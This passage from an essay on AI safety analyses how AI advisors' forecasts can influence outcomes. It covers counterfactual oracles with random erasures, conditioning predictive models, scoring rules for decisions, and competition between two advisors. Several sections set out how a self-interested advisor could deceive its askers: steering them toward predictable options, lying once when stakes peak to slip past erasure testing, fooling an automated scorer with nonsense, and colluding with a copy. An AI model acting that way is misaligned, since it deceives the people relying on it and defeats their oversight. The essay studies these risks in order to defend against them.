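Heitzig therefore requires more. Readers who receive a set may narrow it down and act on only part of it. Whichever part they adopt, the resulting chance of success must be in the set, and every number in the set must result from some such reading. In symbols, a set *C* qualifies if

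*C* = { *f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C* }

where *C*′ is any part of *C*, including the empty set, which stands for no forecast. A theorem by the mathematicians Knaster and Tarski guarantees that there is a single smallest set of this kind, contained in all the others.

A computer can build the set from the bottom up:

1. Start with no forecast. The chance of success is 40%, so 40% goes into the set.
2. If readers hear 40%, their disappointment lowers the chance to 31%, so 31% goes in.
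3. If they hear only 31%, the chance falls to 23%. If they hear both 40% and 31%, it falls to 27%. Both of these go in.
4. Keep adding the results of every possible reading until nothing new appears.

In Heitzig's model, the result is a solid band from 10% to about 26%, with scattered points up to 40%, which would be awkward to tell a founder. If the advisor may report only an unbroken range, the answer is 10% to 40%. The low end is the chance if the advisor gives no forecast, and the high end is the self-consistent forecast that people would reach if they kept hearing the answer and asking again.

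This range leaves out 80% and 90%, because a founder who starts at 40% never reaches them. Heitzig also describes an even-handed version that must include every self-consistent forecast. Its range is 10% to 90%, and a founder who hears it ends up with about a 41% chance, almost the same as if she had never asked.

The advisor has no choice in either case, but the person who picks the rule does. The narrower range leaves out a future in which everyone believes in the company and it succeeds. The wider range includes that future but gives investors little help in deciding whether to invest. Heitzig leaves open which version is better.

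His method also needs good estimates of how people would react to forecasts that nobody publishes. If the founder announces 10% to 40%, she never learns what would have happened if she had announced 90%. An advisor with aims of its own could exploit this by giving false estimates, even though a fixed rule prevents it from choosing among the answers. If it claimed that the chance with no forecast was 85% instead of 40%, the same rule would produce a range of about 85% to 90%.

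Heitzig therefore presents the method as a possible addition to Scientist AI. The predictor would estimate people's reactions without being rewarded for influencing them, and the rule would replace some of the human judgement about what to publish. The two designs don't fit together perfectly, because Bengio and colleagues' program publishes one forecast and Heitzig's publishes a set.

### Would publishing the number move it?

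Before requesting a forecast, an asker who has neither design can still ask whether publishing the number would change it, and whether it has more than one resting place. A resting place is a self-consistent forecast to which the number returns after a small disturbance. The bank has two, at 10% and 90%, with a tipping point at 60%.

A bank supervisor can answer this without knowing the exact formula for *f*, by considering how depositors would react to hearing 20% and to hearing 80%. Suppose the supervisor thinks that 20% would calm them enough to bring the actual chance below 20%, and that 80% would frighten them enough to push it above 80%. If the supervisor is right, and the reaction doesn't jump suddenly, there is a resting place below 20%, another above 80%, and a tipping point in between.

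| Forecast | Would publishing move it? | Resting places | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's rainfall | No | One | Ask, publish and score the advisor |
| A jam on the motorway | Yes, the warning keeps drivers away | One, at 60% | Ask for a self-consistent forecast and allow for some exaggeration |
| A startup's success | Yes, confidence attracts money | 10% and 90% | Ask for the range, or for facts about the product |
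| A run on a bank | Yes, fear causes withdrawals | 10% and 90% | Don't publish a single number from an advisor of unknown aims |

Keeping the forecast private helps if the people who read it can't do much to change the outcome. One saver who learns that a bank has a 90% chance of failing can withdraw her money without causing it to fail. But if the bank's supervisor reads the same forecast and arranges an emergency loan, the chance of failure may fall to 5%, which makes the forecast wrong even though it was private. The supervisor needs to ask instead how likely the bank is to fail with the loan and without it.

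When several different forecasts could each come true if published, the asker can often ask about the present instead. The supervisor could ask how much cash the bank can raise within a week and how much its depositors could withdraw in that time. Publishing those figures might still frighten people, but it wouldn't change how much cash the bank had on the day of the count, and an auditor could check that amount.

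## Asking about a world in which nobody reads the answer

A bank supervisor who wants a forecast can ask how likely a run would be if nobody read the forecast. This question is counterfactual because the supervisor does intend to read it. At some banks, publishing a forecast of 10% would calm depositors enough to make it accurate, and publishing one of 90% would frighten them enough to make it accurate. The counterfactual question has only one correct answer even at those banks, because a forecast that nobody reads can't affect depositors.

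Rewarding an advisor for being right about a world in which nobody reads its answer is difficult if that world never occurs. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose making it occur occasionally, in a design they call the counterfactual oracle.

### How hiding a few answers keeps the rest honest

1. The asker chooses a question whose answer software can look up later, such as a company's share price next Friday.
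2. The advisor answers, but nobody sees the answer yet.
3. A random draw decides what happens next. With a small probability, say 1%, software hides the answer permanently. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure event.
4. After an erasure, the software waits for the outcome, compares it with the hidden answer and rewards the advisor.
5. If there is no erasure, the asker shuts the advisor down with a reward of zero, and only then reads the answer.

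The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the advisor's forecast, *S* is a proper scoring rule, and I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is therefore the probability of an erasure multiplied by the expected score given an erasure. If the score is minus the squared error, this is

−P(E) × [Var(F | E) + (E(F | E) − o)²]

The advisor can't change the probability of an erasure, P(E). It also can't change the variance or expected value of *F* after an erasure, because nobody reads the forecast. It can only reduce the last term, which is zero when *o* = E(F | E), so the best forecast is the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads it.

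This removes the incentive to ruin the chipmaker with a forecast of $1. Forecasting $104, the best estimate if nobody reads the forecast, now has an expected penalty of 1% of 25, or 0.25, compared with 1% of 10,634, or about 106, for forecasting $1. The forecast of $1 would still ruin the company if people read it, but the advisor would gain nothing from that.

The advisor must not be able to predict the draw. If it knew that people would read its answer to a particular question, every possible answer would earn it zero, and it would have no reason to prefer the truth.

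The incentive also works when the list of possible answers is long. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's scheme, the asker can put many questions at once and add up the scores. The asker can also request the most likely outcome and its probability. Suppose the advisor names a candidate for a job and gives a probability *p* that the candidate will get it. The advisor earns 2*p* − *p*² if the candidate gets the job and −*p*² otherwise. If it reports *p* honestly, it earns *p*² on average, which is 0.25 for a candidate with a 50% chance and only 0.09 for one with a 30% chance.

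### Three forecasts for one company

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecasts, the companies earned profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people read them, investors and consumers reacted, and each company earned 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on the published ones.

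For a company that would earn 6 without an announcement, the right forecast under this design is 6. Publishing that forecast raises the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. Publishing 7.8 instead would raise the profit to 8.88, so that forecast would also be wrong. The self-consistent forecast solves *p* = 4.2 + 0.6*p*, which gives 10.5.

| Profit | What it means | When an asker needs it |
|---|---|---|
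| 6 | What the company earns if nobody reads a forecast | To judge the company without the effect of publicity |
| 7.8 | What it earns once people have read "6" | To plan a budget after publishing "6" |
| 10.5 | The forecast that comes true when published | To give the public a figure that will hold |

The first kind of number is also the right one for warnings. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that prevent themselves from coming true. If a traffic service announces a 90% chance of a jam and drivers avoid the motorway, the forecast looks wrong afterwards, but 90% was the chance of a jam if they had all taken their usual road.

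Heitzig objects that the answer "describes the wrong world", because the asker does read it. The startup founder who asks this kind of question is told that her chance of success is 40%, and hearing this lowers it to 31%. The objection is strong if she wants to know her actual chances, but it matters much less if she wants to know how the company would do without the publicity, or if her reaction hardly affects the outcome.

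An asker can avoid the objection by asking what would happen after each possible answer. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, suggest training a predictor on such questions, but say ensuring accurate answers "remains an open problem". If the asker publishes a forecast of 6, nobody observes what would have happened after a forecast of 10. Erasures have an advantage here because some answers do go unread, and software can check those answers.

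Bengio and colleagues, whose publishing program relies on such questions, rule out choosing between versions of a system by how accurate their published forecasts turned out to be. Developers usually save several versions during training and keep the best one. Choosing it this way would reward influence, though less obviously, because the developers might select a version whose forecasts came true because they were published.

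### Predicting the work of human experts

The most useful questions of this kind ask what people would have produced given the time. Wei Dai won the 2019 contest's prize for counterfactual questions with suggestions like this. One, in the thread under *Contest*, was to ask for the best posts that would appear on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, during some future period. If the answer was erased unread, software would wait for the real posts, pick those with the most votes and measure how closely the answer resembled them. Otherwise, researchers could read today roughly what they would have written later.

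Dai's "Plagiarize the future" extends this to newspapers, journals and blogs, so that people could prepare for disasters or speed up any field of research. In another entry, "Superintelligent Agents", the advisor predicts what a committee of people would recommend doing next, and someone or something then does it. The committee might recommend asking about the consequences of several actions before choosing one. The entry's name is fair because the arrangement acts on the world without anyone reviewing each step.

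In another entrant's proposal, the asker promises to watch events for a week if the advisor stays silent, and then to write the most useful possible message to their past self. The advisor predicts that message, which might contain scientific papers or the locations of disasters. Dai noted that this is close to the committee idea, except that a person reads the message before anything happens.

Suppose a city wants engineers to spend a year and $1 million studying its dams. It asks the advisor to predict their report, and promises to commission the study if a random draw erases the answer before anyone reads it. With a 1% chance of erasure, the promise costs the city $10,000 on average, and 99 times out of 100 the city gets the predicted report immediately. The city has to keep its promise, because if the advisor expects it to hire a cheaper team after an erasure, the advisor should predict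 the cheaper team's report instead.

An accurate prediction also includes the experts' mistakes. If the engineers would have missed a crack in a dam, the advisor scores higher by leaving the crack out of its answer, even if it knows the crack is there.

### Messages from a later AI

A commenter asked Dai what would happen if another AI had written some of the predicted posts to manipulate their readers. Suppose researchers ask for the best posts of the next five years, and the advisor expects somebody to build a hostile AI in the third year. That AI could write popular posts aimed at the researchers who had asked for the prediction. An honest advisor with no bad motive would reproduce those posts as well as it could, and the researchers would read the hostile AI's message before anyone had built that AI. A more accurate advisor would make the problem worse because it would reproduce the manipulative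 posts more faithfully.

The entrant who had suggested the message to your past self noticed that a one-week prediction could contain text from much further in the future. If people are still consulting advisors next week, the message they write may include text from the week after, which may include text from the week after that. A hostile AI decades in the future could therefore influence the present through a chain of one-week predictions.

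The thread produced several precautions:

- Ask only about the near future. If the chance of a hostile AI appearing were 2% a year, a five-year question would have about a 10% chance of including one, and a one-week question about a 0.04% chance.
- After an erasure in a forecast that covers *N* days, stop using advisors for *N* days. The advisor predicts a world in which an erasure has just happened, so the pause breaks the chain in exactly that world.
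- Buy "erasure insurance", which compensates clients who go without answers during the pause.
- Predict a private forum used by one safety team, where an outside AI would find it harder to post.

The entrant had concluded that people shouldn't use such oracles if they can give long answers, which Dai thought too categorical. The entrant later called the pause "a big improvement". The pause still offers no protection against a hostile AI that appears during the period a single question covers. Such an AI would have to spend effort in its own world, where nobody read the prediction, to gain power in a world where somebody did. It may not be willing to do that, but an asker shouldn't rely on its unwillingness.

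### Conditioning: describing a world with a human author

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines the same danger in language models. It treats a language model as a predictor of documents. A user supplies the start of a document, or facts about where it came from, and the model predicts the rest. The paper calls this conditioning. It recommends using conditioning to predict people doing difficult work without AI, and it assumes that reading a prediction of what a malign superintelligence would write is always fatal.

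Asking for outstanding work can itself suggest that an AI wrote it. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game was most likely played by two exceptional people, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a machine.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a model assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hostile AI already exists and would publish whatever text the user describes. A user asks for a complete solution to AI safety, dated next year, and the model assigns a 1 in 100,000 chance that people will write one by then. If the text exists, the hostile AI is 100 times more likely than people to have written it, so the model will probably predict the AI's version. If the user instead asks for a modest result that people would reach half the time, the chance that the hostile AI wrote it is only about 0.2%.

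Hubinger and colleagues discuss several ways to make a human author likelier:

- **Describe a world with less AI.** The user can supply news reports that a disaster has destroyed the chip factories, or even that a nuclear war has set back civilisation but spared enough safety researchers to continue their work. This can't remove the 1 in 1,000 chance that a hostile AI already exists and faked the reports.
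- **Predict the past.** Developers can train the model only on documents from before powerful AI existed, but they then lose everything written since.
- **Remove text by AI from the training data.** The model may learn never to predict an AI author. But a hostile AI could persuade people to write what it wanted.
- **Use short, separate predictions.** Feeding a predicted year of research back into the model makes it look as if the research appeared overnight, which suggests an AI author. Separate predictions avoid this, but if each carries an independent 1% risk of predicting a hostile AI, a hundred of them carry a 63% risk that at least one will.
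- **Ask for less.** The user can start with modest requests, make them gradually more ambitious, and stop when the results no longer improve.

I would put most weight on asking for less, because it works directly on the odds in the example.

It also limits what the method can produce, since Hubinger and colleagues accept that nobody can safely use it to get work beyond the ability of any conceivable group of people.

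Hubinger and colleagues also consider telling the model that a random draw has made everyone ignore its output, as in the counterfactual oracle. The model might conclude that an AI tampered with the draw. If it gives tampering a 1 in 1,000 chance, a result that happens by luck once in 100 draws is still probably genuine, but one that happens once in a million draws almost certainly isn't. Other AI systems in the predicted world might also be forecasting what the model would have said. The researchers therefore think the user probably has to describe a world with no powerful AI.

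### Attacks on the automatic scorer

The counterfactual oracle depends on a scorer that the advisor can't fool. For a share price, the scorer only has to subtract one number from another, which is hard to exploit. Comparing two essays is much harder. If a language model judges how similar they are, some strings of nonsense may earn a perfect score. The advisor's whole reward comes from this judge, so it has a strong incentive to find such a string, and the asker would then usually receive nonsense. Using human judges instead would bring back the readers that the design is meant to remove. Dai recognised the problem with language model judges and suggested falling back on a simpler measure of similarity.

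The safest questions for this design are therefore often less useful than the ones that won the prize. Another contest entry avoids the problem by using questions from the forecasting website Metaculus and rewarding the advisor with the points its hidden forecasts would have earned there.

The scorer also has to survive until the outcome is known. Dai pointed out that the advisor can't be rewarded for predicting a disaster that destroys the scorer, so a forecast with no disasters may give a false sense of security.

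### Asking a second advisor after an erasure

An asker whose answer is erased will be tempted to ask another advisor. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this because the first advisor may anticipate it. Suppose the company's owner always publishes a second advisor's forecast after an erasure. If the second advisor forecasts 6, the company earns 7.8, so the first advisor should forecast 7.8. If the second advisor expects the owner to consult a third, it forecasts 7.8 and the first should forecast 8.88. As the chain grows, the first advisor's forecast approaches the self-consistent value of 10.5. For the bank, a similar chain could lead to 10% or 90%, the problem the design was supposed to solve.

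In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes expect people to do this in practice by rewording a question and asking it again. They also show that the problem can arise without erasure. If two companies each ask a counterfactual oracle about the price of computer chips, each oracle ignores the effect of its own forecast but accounts for the effect of the other's, so together they may settle on a self-fulfilling forecast.

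An asker can promise not to repeat a question, but can't promise that a rival company won't ask it. Rubi and Johannes consider asking about a world where nobody can build an oracle. The answers might still include useful safety research, but they would be a poor guide to policy in a world full of AI. Nobody knows how to train an advisor on such questions either, since no random draw can produce such a world.

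### Motives that training may not produce

The reward formula shows which answers score highest, but not what an advisor trained with it will aim for. Rubi and Johannes point out that an advisor trained only on historical records gets no examples of its own forecasts affecting anything. It would score the same whether it predicted the real world or one where nobody reads the forecast, so training can't distinguish between the two.

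Training on hidden answers helps with this, but it is slow. If the advisor needs 500 scored answers to learn, and the asker hides and scores only 1% of its answers, it has to answer about 50,000 questions. Holtman proposes a version that hides answers only inside the advisor's model of the world. The advisor works out the best forecast of what would happen if people saw a blank screen, then shows that forecast to real people. The asker gets every answer, but because the advisor never observes anyone looking at a blank screen, it has to learn from similar cases, such as people who received the answer to an unrelated question.

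An advisor may still have other motives when its answers are hidden. If it wants the highest total score over its lifetime, it might use the answers people do read to get easier questions later. Rubi and Johannes think honest reporting has an advantage because it is simpler than working out how to manipulate people, but they know of no way to guarantee it.

Erasures let the asker test the advisor without the advisor recognising the test, provided it can't predict the draw. An advisor that often lies will soon get bad scores. One that lies only once, when the pension fund is about to make its largest investment, has a 99% chance that the draw won't hide that answer. A true answer chosen to steer the fund would score well even if it were hidden.

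The fund can limit what such an advisor could cost it by combining erasures with a fixed list and a cap on its stake.

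## Asking what each option would lead to

A bank supervisor might ask how likely a bank is to fail with an emergency loan and how likely it is to fail without one. The answers are conditional forecasts. Each describes what would happen if the supervisor took a given option, so it can't become wrong just because the supervisor reads it and reacts.

### What fixing the reaction achieves

Sometimes no single forecast can be correct. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak is above 50%. In this simplified example, distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always happens. If the advisor announces 90%, the government acts and there is no outbreak. If it announces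 10%, the government does nothing and the outbreak happens. Every forecast is wrong because the government's response changes abruptly at 50%.

Two conditional forecasts solve this problem. The advisor can say that there will be an outbreak without distancing and none with it, and both statements stay correct whatever the government does next.

Asking what each option would lead to works reliably only if the forecast affects the outcome through the choice of option and in no other way. If the supervisor publishes the forecast about the bank, depositors will read it too, and they may react to it whether or not the bank gets the loan. The supervisor should therefore ask how likely the bank is to fail if it gets the loan and the forecast stays confidential.

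Vague options also give the advisor room to influence events. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a diner who asks about several restaurants without saying what they would order at each. A forecast that they won't enjoy the meal may lead them to order something cheap. Similarly, "lend to the bank" leaves the advisor more room than "lend £2 billion for six months".

The question must also be about the effect of the choice. Supervisors mostly lend to banks in trouble, so banks that receive loans may fail more often than other banks even if every loan helps. An advisor that reports how often banks with loans fail has not told the supervisor what effect a loan would have.

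### Why the advisor prefers predictable options

The asker carries out only one option, so nobody can score the forecasts for the others. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 how an advisor can exploit this. Suppose a drug company can afford only one trial. Its asthma drug has a 50% chance of success, and its migraine drug has a 25% chance. The company will test whichever drug the advisor says is more likely to succeed.

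The advisor's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, which is a proper scoring rule. Scores closer to zero are better.

| | Asthma drug | Migraine drug | Company tests | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecasts | 50% | 25% | Asthma drug | 0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.69 |
| Steering forecasts | 20% | 25% | Migraine drug | 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56 |

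The advisor improves its own score by understating the asthma drug's chances, which halves the company's chance of success. Its record will also look excellent, because its forecast for the migraine drug was accurate and nobody ever tests its false forecast for the asthma drug.

As with the bank run, the advisor gains because the outcome becomes more predictable. Under this rule, an honest forecast earns −0.20 on average for an option that is 95% likely to fail, but −0.50 for one that is 80% likely to succeed. The advisor has no reason to steer the choice when the best option is also the most predictable.

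In a more alarming case from Hudson, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. An advisor that gives a single number scores best by announcing 70%, which keeps these patients from getting the care. Asking for the risk both with and without extra care doesn't remove the problem. Under the quadratic score, honest forecasts lead to extra care and earn 0.68 on average. If the advisor instead says that the risk with extra care is 95%, the unit withholds it, and the accurate forecast of 90% without it earns 0.82.

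Othman and Sandholm proved that this problem is general. If the asker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that ignores which outcomes the asker wants can guarantee that a single advisor will do best by leading the asker to the best option.

Paying experts for improving on an existing forecast gives them another reason to steer the decision. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, describe a manager choosing between two software developers. Current forecasts give Developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and Developer B an 80% chance. An expert thinks the correct figures are 70% and 80%. If the expert reports this honestly, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, because the forecast for B was already right. If the expert instead makes B look incompetent, the manager hires A, and the expert can earn something for improving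 the forecast for A.

### Choosing at random some of the time

Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that the asker can restore the incentive for honesty by giving every option some chance. The drug company could test the better-looking drug with probability 99% and the other with probability 1%. It would then divide the advisor's score by the probability of the choice it made. If *S*₁ is the expected score for the favoured drug and *S*₂ the expected score for the other, the advisor expects

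0.99 × (*S*₁ / 0.99) + 0.01 × (*S*₂ / 0.01) = *S*₁ + *S*₂

The probabilities cancel, so the advisor can't gain by changing which drug the company favours. If it says 20% for the asthma drug, it now loses 0.22 on average, whichever drug the company then favours.

The asker has to be willing to carry out whichever option the draw selects. A drug company might accept a 1% chance of testing the worse drug, but no hospital should withhold life-saving care to keep its advisor honest. Chen and colleagues call it "simply not credible" that a manager would risk hiring the slower developer. If the advisor expects the asker to ignore an inconvenient draw, it has a reason to steer again.

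The asker can make bad choices rarer, but this makes the scores more extreme. If an option has a one in a million chance of being selected, its score is multiplied by a million when the draw selects it. An AI would also need an enormous number of training examples to learn from such rare events. Random draws do much less harm with the counterfactual oracle, because an unlucky draw there only hides an answer.

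### Paying the advisor by results

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules*, the advisor recommends one option and gets a stake in the result. Suppose the drug company offers the advisor 100 shares that each pay $1 if the trial succeeds. The first share costs 1 cent, the second costs 2 cents, and so on up to $1.

If the advisor recommends the asthma drug, each share is worth 50 cents on average, so the advisor buys 50 shares and expects a profit of $12.25. If it recommends the migraine drug, it buys 25 shares and expects a profit of only $3. It therefore recommends the better drug, and the number of shares it buys shows the drug's chance of success.

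Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, in general, the asker can't reward the advisor for revealing anything more about the outcome than the expected value of the recommended option. If the company also paid for accurate forecasts of side effects, it might tempt the advisor to recommend a worse drug with more predictable side effects. When there are several advisors, none can be allowed to profit if the drug fails, so the company can't let sceptics bet against it as they could in a stock market.

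Boeken and colleagues found a way to also reward accuracy if the asker knows how far apart the options are. Suppose the company gives 1 point for a successful trial and knows that the drugs' chances of success differ by more than 20 percentage points. It can then add a bonus of up to 0.2 points for an accurate forecast. Even with the full bonus, recommending the migraine drug would earn 0.45 points on average, less than the 0.5 points from recommending the asthma drug without a bonus. But before it asks, the company may not know how much the drugs' chances differ.

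The main drawback of rewarding the advisor by results is that the company must be able to measure what it wants. A drug can pass its trial and still harm patients later. Hudson adds that the outcome may change what the asker wants, or whether the asker can report it properly. An advisor rewarded this way is also no longer indifferent to what happens in the world and is trying to produce a result through the asker, a danger Michael Wilson warned about in 2005. I would use this method only for results that are easy to measure and hard to fake.

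### Scoring two advisors against each other

Hudson's solution rewards accuracy without requiring the asker to define a good result in advance. Two advisors give forecasts for every option. Once the outcome is known, each receives its own score minus its rival's:

reward = *s*(own forecast) − *s*(rival's forecast)

where *s* is a proper scoring rule, applied only to the option the asker took. If the advisors disagree about an option, the asker believes the more favourable forecast.

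An advisor can't change its rival's forecast, so for any option it does best by being accurate. It also gains nothing by steering the asker towards a predictable option, because that raises both advisors' scores equally and leaves the difference between them the same.

This doesn't yet rule out a case in which both advisors lie. To do that, Hudson shows that whenever their lies would lead the asker to the wrong option, at least one of them could do better by telling the truth. The drug company shows how this works:

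- Both advisors say 20% for the asthma drug, so the company tests the migraine drug and both earn zero. If one of them switches to the true figure of 50%, the company believes it and tests the asthma drug. The truthful advisor then earns 0.22 and its rival loses 0.22.
- One advisor says 60% for the migraine drug, so the company tests it. The other can say 25%, the true figure, without changing the company's choice. It earns 0.25 and the exaggerator loses 0.25.

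The only stable result is that the company tests the asthma drug and both advisors forecast its chances correctly. Hudson also proves that only this kind of competition achieves that result, unless the scoring rule depends on which outcomes the asker wants. Developers are therefore unlikely to create the right incentives by accident.

The forecast for the rejected drug can still be wrong. In this example, both advisors could give the migraine drug any chance between about 8% and 50%, and neither would gain by correcting it. Below 8%, one of them could gain by exaggerating the drug's chances to get the company to test it, because its rival's forecast would be even less accurate. The company can therefore rely on the choice, but it shouldn't use the rejected drug's forecast to plan next year's research. If it needs accurate forecasts for several options, it can choose at random among those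 it would be content to carry out. Unlike the method of Chen and colleagues, this doesn't require giving disastrous options any chance of being chosen.

The method also works with long lists. The asker can split 1,000 options in half, ask what would follow from choosing within each half, keep the better half, and repeat. Ten rounds are enough to find the best option.

#### The experiments

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight options and eight possible outcomes. A simulated asker read the networks' forecasts and was more likely to choose options that looked good. The training deliberately let the networks learn from how their forecasts affected the asker's choice.

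Networks trained in the ordinary way became very accurate at predicting the outcome of the option the asker chose. Their accuracy across all the options rose at first and then fell sharply, and the asker's results stopped improving. The networks had learned to steer the asker towards options that were easy to predict. When Hudson scored the networks against a rival, their accuracy kept improving, both on the chosen option and across all the options, and the asker did better.

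In another experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same network reduced the steering faster and further than removing the reward for it. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the reward. These results show the incentives can work in training, but the asker was a short formula, and a capable advisor would have many more ways to influence a person.

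### What the competition assumes

Hudson's proof assumes that both advisors know the true probabilities. Suppose one of them does, but its rival knows nothing about either drug and says 50% for both. The company averages the two forecasts, which Hudson's proof also allows with two advisors. If the informed advisor is honest, the company tests the asthma drug and both advisors earn zero. If it says 20% for the asthma drug, that drug's average falls to 35%, while the migraine drug's average is 37.5%. The company then tests the migraine drug and the informed advisor earns 0.13. The lie from Othman and Sandholm's example again earns more than honesty, because it steers the company towards the drug for which the rival's forecast is less accurate.

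Using two copies of the same model makes their knowledge more similar, but it may also make collusion easier. If both copies answer 20% for the asthma drug, each earns zero, the same as if both were honest. Colluding therefore doesn't lower their earnings if each can rely on the other not to switch.

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe an arrangement that can work when the advisors know different things. One advisor recommends an option, and the company pays it by results. The other forecasts what that option will lead to, and the company pays it for accuracy. The forecaster can't overrule the recommendation, so it can't steer the company towards an option that is easier to predict. But the company still has to measure the result it wants.

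The methods based on accuracy also assume that the advisors care only about their scores. An advisor that wants the company to test the migraine drug for some other reason can say 60% and accept the loss of 0.25. This is easy when the company believes the more favourable forecast, because an honest rival can't change the company's mind. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for experts who have a stake in the decision. The company could pay an advisor enough to offset its stake, but it would have to know what the advisor wanted and how much. That may be possible with a consultant who owns shares in a rival firm, but it is much harder with an AI whose aims are unknown.

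### When the asker can't set the advisor's rewards

People who have no control over an AI's training can still ask about specific options and say who will read the answer. They should pay particular attention to a forecast that makes them reject an option, because they will probably never find out whether the forecast was right. Before dropping the asthma drug, the company could ask what evidence supports the 20% figure and have its own scientists check that evidence. It could also get a forecast from a different developer's system and investigate any large disagreement.

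If a similar choice comes up many times and mistakes do little harm, the asker can try the rejected option on a few randomly chosen occasions. Suppose an online shop regularly asks which of two page layouts will increase sales, and the advisor gives each rejected layout a 20% chance of doing so. The shop tries ten of the rejected layouts, chosen at random, and five increase sales. If the forecasts were right, five or more would succeed only about 3% of the time. The shop can't tell whether the advisor was steering its choices or was just mistaken, but it should stop trusting those forecasts.

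Repeated choices also allow a fairer measure of accuracy. Boeken and colleagues compare the forecast with how often the outcome occurred, and subtract an estimate of the gap that chance alone would produce. An advisor scored this way gets no advantage from easy predictions. But the method needs at least two results for each option the asker uses, and it can't detect a lie about an option that nobody tries. It suits a hospital with hundreds of similar patients much better than a government deciding whether to go to war.

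For a one-time decision, the asker's best protection is still to leave disastrous options off the list. If the advisor steers the drug company to the migraine drug, the company's chance of success falls by 25 percentage points, a loss it may be able to withstand.

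## Breaking a large question into smaller ones

Decomposition is researchers' term for splitting a large question into smaller ones and checking each answer separately. Suppose a city asks an advisor whether to build a tram loop or a cross-town line, and the advisor recommends the loop. The council can't check this answer, because the right choice depends on hundreds of facts about streets, costs and passengers. But it can count the passengers on today's buses and look up what other cities paid for their trams.

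Breaking a large question into smaller ones should help because each part may be small enough to check, and one false answer may not be enough to change the decision. If the loop is £80 million better, an advisor that prefers the cross-town line has to hide more than £80 million of errors in the calculation to make that line look better. The council can then look hardest at the items large enough to contain those errors.

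### Answering with help on the parts

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turns this idea into a way of training AI called iterated amplification. Training starts with a person and an AI that knows nothing.

1. The AI answers at random, so the person answers the easy questions alone. The AI learns to copy those answers.
2. The person splits a slightly harder question into easy ones, puts these to copies of the AI, and combines the replies.
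3. The AI learns to give the combined answer directly.
4. The person uses the improved AI to answer still harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

If this works, the AI will approximate the work of an enormous team of copies of the person. The person never has to judge a hard answer as a whole, and the AI can learn from a split even if it improves the answer only a little.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks. In one, the AI had to say where an item would end up after up to 63 repeats of the same shuffle of 64 items. To follow an item through 32 shuffles, you can ask where 16 shuffles would take it, and then where another 16 would take it from there. The AI learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. But a fixed program did the splitting, so these tests can't show whether people can split real questions well.

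The finished AI answers in one step, without producing the sub-questions, and its method may be completely different from the person's. A council that wants to check the parts therefore has to ask for them.

### A tram network in ten questions

Christiano and colleagues sketched how someone might split a comparison of two transit designs into smaller questions. The table adapts their sketch for the council, which would ask each question about both designs.

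| Branch | Sub-question | Can the council check the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | How many people travel these routes today? | Yes, by counting them |
| Usefulness | How many passengers can the trams carry in the busiest hour? | Yes, from the size of the trams and the timetable |
| Usefulness | How long is an average journey, including the wait? | Yes, by recalculating it from the timetable |
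| Usefulness | How many people will use the network in ten years? | Only by waiting ten years |
| Cost | What did similar projects cost? | Yes, from published accounts |
| Cost | Why might this one cost more or less? | Partly, because engineers can judge each reason |
| Cost | What will maintenance cost each year? | Partly, from other cities' records |
| Cost | What interest would the city pay on its debt? | Yes, by asking lenders |
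| Risk | What could go badly wrong? | Partly, because the council can check each risk but not whether the list is complete |
| Values | How much extra cost is a faster journey worth? | No, the council has to decide |

The council can fully check half of these answers, which is much better than checking none, but the passenger forecast may still decide the result. If the advisor predicts twice as many passengers for the cross-town line, nine honest answers to the other questions may make no difference.

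Bowkis and colleagues expect difficult questions about AI safety to leave similar gaps, but they argue that splitting a question is still useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole.

The last question in the table is about values. Christiano and colleagues hope the AI would learn to make such judgements from the way people combine answers. Someone who doubts the advisor's aims has good reason to answer this question themselves.

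### Errors add up

Suppose a conclusion is right only if 100 separate answers are all right, and each answer is 99% reliable. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Raising that chance to 90% would require each answer to be about 99.9% reliable. In tests by Christiano and colleagues, accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of splitting, because every answer depended on several others.

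Asking three advisors and taking the majority answer helps a great deal if their errors are independent. Each part is then wrong only 0.03% of the time, and all 100 parts are right 97% of the time. Three copies of one AI would help much less because they tend to share mistakes.

Checks also reduce the errors, though people make mistakes when they check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes accepting a claim only if it passes a series of checks, however persuasive the AI's argument for it is. The asker needs upper limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If these limits are 5% and 2%, a false claim gets through one check at most 7% of the time, and through three independent checks at most once in about 2,900 tries.

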